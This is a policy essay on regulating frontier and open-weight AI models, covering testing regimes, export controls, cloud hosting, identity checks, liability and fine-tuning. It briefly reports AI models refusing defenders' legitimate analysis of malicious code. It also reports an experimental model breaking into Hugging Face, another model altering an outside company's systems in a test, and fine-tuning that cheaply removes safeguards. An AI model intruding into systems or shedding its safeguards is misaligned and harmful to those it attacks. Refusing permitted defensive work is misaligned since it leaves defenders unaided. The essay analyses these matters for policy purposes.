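OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, and that policymakers would still have to create much of what the system needs, including thresholds and institutions to assess models. Anthropic's proposal has a similar problem, as the company acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The companies have also backed different versions of a Massachusetts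 bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue, while OpenAI's did neither.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that evaluators work inside the companies and that the government be able to block risky training as well as risky releases. The power to block training could help against misuse, because thieves can steal a dangerous model before its release. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though this delay mainly addresses automated AI research. Amodei opposes a general pause.

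Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. The charge has some force, because testing costs burden small companies more than large ones and Anthropic would gain customers if rules held back open-weight models. The thresholds exempt most start-ups, but a company trying to catch up would cross them just as it began to compete.

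However, Anthropic's commercial interest does not show that the danger is invented. Much of the evidence about open-weight models comes from UK AISI and CAISI, which have no products to sell. The rules would also apply to Anthropic. Whether the rules unfairly favoured large companies would depend largely on who paid for the evaluations and whether open and closed models had to meet the same standard.

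An American law would also face a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Published criteria and quick access to a court would help protect speech. The present federal arrangement, which Conner (2026) describes in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system, still had no published criteria in mid-October.

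### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, much of the technology industry signed an open letter opposing such limits. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatory companies at 235 by early August. They included Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

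Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues for openness partly on security grounds, since attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models they can study and adapt. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects many people.

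An incident that summer supports the point about defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the victim's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. These refusals were false positives, and the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Giving verified defenders better access to hosted models might have solved the same problem, but only if they had received it before the attack.

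Amodei replied on July 27 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese ones. He argued that such a ban would not reduce misuse because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

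Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The letter's claim is based on experience with open-source software, where publishing a flaw lets many people repair it. That experience is a reasonable guide for cybersecurity but a poor one for biology, because people can't be immunized as quickly as software can be patched.

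Neither side wants to ban all open-weight models, but they disagree about how much evidence should be needed to justify a restriction. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time an open-weight model has demonstrably caused serious harm, nobody can withdraw it. Testing before release is therefore the better rule for the most dangerous capabilities.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the federal review should include open-weight models. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that exempting that version from testing would make little sense, since more people would be able to run it.

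Some critics consider such a review pointless because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, but this is only partly convincing because a closed model's host can screen training data and close accounts. A stronger answer is that a review need not rely on the safeguards. The government could require developers to test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base its decision on the results.

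### Release rules that tighten with capability

A rule of this kind would set different conditions for models of different ability, and stricter ones for open releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an open-weight developer should respond to a lower level of measured capability than a host would. Nobody can reverse an open release, whereas a host can reduce some of the risk through safeguards and access limits.

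The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that should lead to stronger safety measures. To judge how close a model is to causing harm, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. A model with a given test score could therefore be acceptable to host but not to release openly. Open release could become acceptable later, with no change in the score, after likely targets had improved their defences.

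Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It is significant that a leading publisher of open-weight models accepts this reasoning. But the framework is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

A law would have to set those thresholds and provide a way to check them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. It recommends giving governments the power to harmonise, verify and enforce these thresholds.

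Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, would block the release of an open-weight model only in exceptional cases. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he asks for clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any such model met the first condition.

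A simple calculation shows why the second condition is important. Let p be the chance that a release would lead to a catastrophe, H the damage and s the share of that risk a restriction would prevent. The restriction is worthwhile if p × H × s is greater than its cost. If p is 1%, H is $100 billion and the restriction costs $200 million in lost benefits, it must prevent more than a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. If an equally capable foreign model is already available, the restriction may prevent almost none.

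Waiting for clear evidence also carries risks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, the spread of hardware, or better algorithms could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. Because the point of no return may pass unnoticed, he recommends early, relatively cheap measures. Testing fits that advice better than a general ban because it delays the release of a safe model by weeks while preserving the option to stop an unsafe one.

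### Export controls at chokepoints

Export controls could influence foreign developers, whom an ordinary domestic law may not reach, but they have done little about published weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that open-weight models have avoided licensing because nobody can contain their distribution once they are published. According to an essay in Just Security, controlling these models would require checking the identity of everyone who downloads one. That would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

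*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the places a technology has to pass through. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because few companies make them and, unlike weights, they can't be copied over the internet. Amodei argues that denying China powerful American chips would also reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing the training of models that American law can't reach.

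Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that export controls limited Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers learned to use computing power more efficiently. Smugglers also get around the controls. The US Justice Department broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Other companies rented chips abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the US has required licences since November 19, 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

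Legal controls could also target distillation, because a company that wants to copy Claude's abilities has to send it millions of requests. Amodei wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation. The industry letter agrees that unlawful copying needs a remedy but warns against treating all distillation as theft, since developers also use it legitimately.

Chip controls and action against distillation would make open-weight models take longer to catch up with hosted models, so safeguards on hosted models would stay useful for longer. They could do nothing about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public.

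### Platforms and cloud companies

MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model would be enforceable, because most people get such models from a few websites and many run them on rented computers. Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to obey an American order to stop distributing or running the model. It would become an underground product that ordinary companies avoid.

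He compares such a ban with laws on guns and on images of child abuse, which do some good even though criminals break them. The comparison is partly fair. A ban would remove the easiest route for someone acting on impulse, and a platform's duty could extend to the thousands of models altered to remove their refusals. But unlike sharing abuse images, privately using a model that has already been downloaded may leave no evidence for police to find.

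The effect would also depend on the model's size. Kimi K3 needs powerful servers, so refusing to rent them to unknown customers would be a real obstacle for an individual. It would not stop anyone from running a smaller model on a laptop, and smaller models tend to become capable of any particular attack over time.

Just Security's essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government test Chinese models and publish the results, then write standards for cloud companies and coding platforms, and only then consider narrow restrictions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write such standards but cannot make them binding. They can become binding by other means, as when one of its security guidelines became a condition of defence contracts. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust testing capacity.

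For the final step, the Commerce Department could use its existing powers over foreign technology. It has used them to bar the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in 2025 to restrict a whole category, connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian technology. A similar rule could stop American companies from hosting particular models.

The cloud companies currently promise little safety testing of the models they offer. According to the essay, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer. The essay also reports that Amazon and Google had never publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model for safety. A duty to test models before offering them would therefore change what these companies do, although a customer could still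 switch to a foreign provider.

### Identity checks for high-risk uses

A legal duty to check identity could work like the European rules on explosives precursors. Companies would verify and record the identity of customers who wanted advanced help with hacking or virology, and give refused applicants a way to appeal.

Public rules could help companies decide more fairly whom to trust. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence but make it much harder for academics who study attacks to get it. A licence that several companies recognised would spare such researchers from applying to each one and make it harder for an attacker rejected by one company to succeed with another.

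Checks of this kind have weaknesses that a law would not remove. The activist who attacked European political groups with Claude used keys stolen from legitimate customers. An approved scientist can also have bad intentions. And the duty could apply only to a company that controls access, so anyone with a sufficiently capable open-weight model would never be checked.

### Liability

The state laws give victims no specific right to make a developer pay for harm that a user causes. A liability rule could create that right, and it would give companies a financial reason to install safeguards that no regulator had thought to require. In the earlier example, a classifier cost its developer $10 million a year and prevented $50 million of harm to others. A developer liable for more than a fifth of that harm would save money by using the classifier.

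Buytaert would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, model libraries for the origin and integrity of files, companies that build products for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers have separate duties. The approach suits open-weight models, which several parties handle before anyone uses them. Anthropic's framework would also preserve liability, because companies that complied with its testing rules could still be sued under state law.

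Liability works poorly for the worst disasters. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that prevented the attack for $10 million a year would be well worth it for society. But a company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it would save money by doing without the safeguard.

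A victim also has to show which model helped the attacker, and this may be impossible if the attacker ran it privately. Victims would therefore often have the most trouble suing the developers whose models are hardest to monitor.

### Enforcement across borders

A court may find it even harder to collect damages from a company in another country, and every other proposal has a similar problem. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop attackers elsewhere from getting similar abilities. The strongest open-weight models in UK AISI's tests came from China, so a rule that bound only American companies would not cover the models most useful to attackers.

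The United States has some leverage over foreign developers that want American customers. MacCarthy proposes requiring safety testing for all models, open and closed, before they can enter the American market, and using this requirement in negotiations with China. A developer that gives its weights away could give up that market, but it would lose paying customers for its hosted service.

Amodei accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it serves China's interests too. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. Both governments want to stop those crimes, but each also sees advanced AI as a source of military power. An agreement on testing for biological risks therefore looks more achievable than one on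 hacking, which both governments use for espionage.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. Stephen Casper and his co-authors imagine that such an attack has happened and work backwards to its causes. They define a major event using the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws, and make nine falsifiable predictions.

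Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a very large attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. This prediction is fairly safe, because it covers most of the models an attacker could choose and would fail only if the attacker used a well-protected hosted model. Laws that mainly improve practices at the most careful companies would therefore do little about the models that Casper and his co-authors expect an attacker to use.

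### Fine-tuning and what a law can measure

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. He cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's own service. A ban on open weights would not prevent this. It would also push people towards unmonitored tools and deprive poorer countries of models they cannot afford to train.

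Closed models do need protection against fine-tuning, but control of the weights makes more difference than the argument implies. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model. Gomes's evidence that restrictions lead people to hide their use of AI includes a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows how office workers respond to inconvenient rules, but it is weak evidence of how people planning attacks would behave.

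Gomes identifies a more serious problem in European law. The European Commission's guidelines give new duties to someone who modifies a general-purpose model only if the change is significant. But removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power, so the most dangerous changes may not count as significant. Regulators could instead base the rule on how the altered model behaves, but only because researchers have developed ways to measure changes in refusals, as TamperBench does.

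Other proposals depend on technical work in the same way. A regulator cannot require a model to resist jailbreaks without a defined set of attacks to test it against, such as the one in FAR.AI's minimal standard. A licence for virologists has little use unless the developer can give licence holders abilities that other users don't have, for example through separate classifiers, or through modular training if that proves workable in large models. The order against Fable 5 led to a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

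These measurements also have to keep up with the models. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete grows almost sixfold each year.

Gomes would eventually build enforcement into chips, which would record training runs and limit large unverified jobs. This might let a government detect some fine-tuning of released models, which no current law or safeguard can do. He acknowledges that older chips would lack these features, that verification would be difficult on a large scale, and that monitoring people's computers would threaten civil liberties. Someone fine-tuning a small model on hardware they already own would probably escape detection for years.
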